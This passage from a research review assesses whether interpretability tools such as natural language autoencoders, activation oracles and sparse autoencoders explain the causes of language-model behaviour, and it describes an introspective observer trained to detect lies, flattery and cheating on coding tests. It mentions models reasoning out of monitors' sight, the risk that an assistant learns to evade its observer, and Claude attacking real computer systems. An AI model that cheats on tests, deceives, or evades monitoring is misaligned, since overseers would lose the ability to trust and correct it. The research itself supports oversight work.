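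3. The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. It runs about 10 to 15 such experiments per case.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the code gives 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had apparently caused it.

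Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the labels clear, the researchers counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false only if it was at most 15. The false claims are not easy to spot, because the investigator thought each one worth testing.

### No improvement from reading activations

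The researchers then asked a language model, the predictor, to estimate the probability that each claim was true. In the baseline condition, it saw only the transcript and the claim. In the other conditions, it could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The table shows the AUC for three predictors on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
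|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions considerably worse. Results for a second target, Qwen3-8B, were similar. Allowing more consultations or more token positions changed little. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings and found none that helped.

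The NLA descriptions usually mentioned both parts of a claim, the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. A judge found a description that stated the causal link for only three of 479 true claims. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information about whether a claim was true. Adding them to the predictions made from the transcript raised the AUC by just 0.001, which suggests that the transcript already contained most of that information.

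The NLA changed some of the predictor's answers, and more than four-fifths of those changes were towards "this edit will have no effect". Accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. The predictor seems to have treated causes that the descriptions didn't mention as absent.

Descriptions can also suggest a false cause. In an early run, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not named. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known example. But Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour.

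### What the null result covers

The tie between the baseline and the tools is more informative in the CHIVE study than in Li and colleagues' benchmark, where even a perfect verbalizer would probably have tied with the control. In the CHIVE study, the predictor had the transcript in every condition, and a tool with any useful extra information could have raised the predictor's score.

However, every cause in the study was visible in the prompt. The labels come from prompt edits, and the researchers kept only behaviour with a fairly concrete cause. These conditions favour someone who reads the transcript closely. Auditors have most reason to use a verbalizer when the transcript doesn't show the cause, such as when the model has a suspicion it doesn't state. The study doesn't measure how well the tools work in those cases.

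Karvonen and colleagues regard their result mainly as a bad sign for those harder cases. It is a bad sign for process claims, because descriptions that rarely connect a cause to its effect in simple cases are unlikely to do so in difficult ones. It is less worrying for content claims, because an auditor can still learn that a model represented a grader, even if the description leaves open what difference the grader made.

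The study also excluded steering, because a predictor that could change the target's activations could have approximated the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result therefore applies to reading descriptions, not to using them to design interventions. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

All three tools had done well in earlier audits of models with planted secrets. The researchers attribute the difference to the kind of evidence available. A planted secret such as "moon" stands out in a description because nothing in the conversation suggests it. The cause of a natural error is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name, which readers would expect to see in a description anyway.

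Defenders of NLAs often reply that descriptions are meant to suggest hypotheses, which other methods can then test. Karvonen and colleagues checked how much help is needed to come up with such hypotheses. They described four behaviours from the original NLA study to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for their five best guesses at the cause, ten times each. The cause the NLA had pointed to was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time in every case. For the rigged calculator, it was always the first guess.

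The comparison is somewhat unfair to the NLA because the researchers already knew the answers when they described the behaviour. Earlier work had also reported rhyme planning in a Claude model, and the guessing models' training data may have included those reports. Still, the result suggests that auditors more often lack ways to choose between hypotheses than hypotheses themselves. NLAs may still help auditors search thousands of transcripts for something worth explaining.

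### Pressure, answer and the missing link

Sood isolates the same gap in a smaller experiment, reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*. Sood asked two open models survey questions with no correct answer, once plainly and once with some pressure, such as a claim that most people chose option C. A trial counted as swayed if the answer moved to the suggested option. Sood then used a simple classifier to try to recover three facts from the words in the NLA descriptions of the run with pressure.

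The descriptions revealed the model's answer with an AUC of at least 0.98, and the direction of the pressure with an AUC of at least 0.81 where Sood could measure it. They were much worse at revealing whether the pressure had changed the answer, with an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A probe on the same activations scored 0.68 and 0.86 for the two kinds of pressure Sood tested it on, so at least some of the missing information was available to the verbalizer.

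Pairing each question with a pressure-free run is a sound design, and the main finding agrees with the CHIVE study and with Denamganaï's test of hints. The finding still needs some caution because the classifier counts only words and pairs of words, so it could miss a statement that a careful reader would understand. The probe's advantage was also large for one kind of pressure but small for the other, and both NLAs were among the smaller ones that Anthropic has released.

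Sood also suggests that the link is missing because training may never have rewarded the verbalizer for saying whether the pressure had worked. Adding a true sentence about this improved reconstruction no more than adding a false one. The explanation is plausible but not established, because the reconstructor may have been trained on few such sentences, and the test used a different set of questions, on which the descriptions predicted the swayed answers fairly well.

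In one control, Sood planted the same unusual word in every description of a swayed run and asked a language model to tell swayed from unswayed runs. The word should have let the model get every answer right, but the model scored 43% on one set and 70.5% on the other. It may have ignored the word because it was judging the descriptions by their meaning. Even so, researchers who use a model to judge whether descriptions lack something should first check that it can find what they have planted.

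### Training on the outcomes of experiments

Another training signal might reward a model for getting causes right if reconstruction doesn't. Karvonen and colleagues trained each of two Qwen models on about 40,000 CHIVE claims to predict how edits would change its own behaviour. For each question, the model saw one of its own transcripts and answered yes or no. Both models improved substantially on new cases, including transcripts from simulated safety tests and prompts with planted hints, neither of which appeared in training. On the new CHIVE cases, their AUCs were within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's when it read the same transcripts.

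These models had learned to predict behaviour, but not necessarily by consulting their internal states. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about one of them, the model learning about itself did no better than the other. The researchers also trained models on full written explanations. On new cases, the explanations helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

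*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a more favourable result. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B an extra role, the observer, which answers questions about what the assistant did or would do. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and can draw on everything the assistant computed while reading and writing the transcript, not just one saved activation.

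In the first stage of training, the observer learned to predict the assistant's replies and to spot traits caused by a hidden instruction, such as talking like a pirate. In the second, the researchers rewarded it for correct predictions, including predictions about CHIVE-style edits. Throughout both stages, they trained the assistant to keep behaving as it had before. They then tested the observer on five tasks it had not been trained on, such as detecting lies, flattery and attempts to cheat on coding tests.

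| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, applied to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| Honesty training | 0.864 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Follow-up question to the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two other models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The researchers attribute part of the observer's success to privileged access, because two larger models trained on the same data did much worse. But both models scored well below a different model that read the transcripts without this training, so they may have been poor monitors for other reasons. The CHIVE study found no advantage for self-knowledge in a more closely matched comparison.

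Predicting the effects of edits may not have contributed much either. The observer reached 0.904 with the first stage of training alone. The second stage mainly improved its answers after written reasoning, from 0.719 to 0.823, which is no better than a large external model scored.

The training also changed the assistant under observation, so results for the trained assistant may not apply to the original. After training, every other method worked better on average, and the AUC of follow-up questions to the assistant rose from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because it could learn to evade the observer. They tested only one model, with only 40 examples of cheating on code. They used only yes-or-no questions, so the results don't show whether the observer's explanations in its own words are accurate.

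### Current use in monitoring and investigations

Developers are acting before these questions are settled. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work and now favours research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

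Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The compute NLAs need limits what they can contribute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to describe every token while a production model trains, although sparse autoencoders and probes might be feasible at that scale. In their audits, they use NLA descriptions to suggest explanations, then check these with other methods.

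Mistakes in the descriptions matter less for monitoring. A monitor has to flag transcripts that deserve a closer look, and it can do this with descriptions that get details and causes wrong, as long as they mention deception or a grader more often when there is a problem. Developers can measure how often this happens on cases with known answers.

Anthropic's interpretability team also investigates why models misbehaved, including cases where Claude attacked real computer systems, and helps explain the causes to the public. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted or on which parts of the context drove its decision. Conclusions about either are process claims. Investigators can use a description to choose which state to change, but before naming that state as the cause, they still have to change it and compare the result with that of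 an equally plausible edit.
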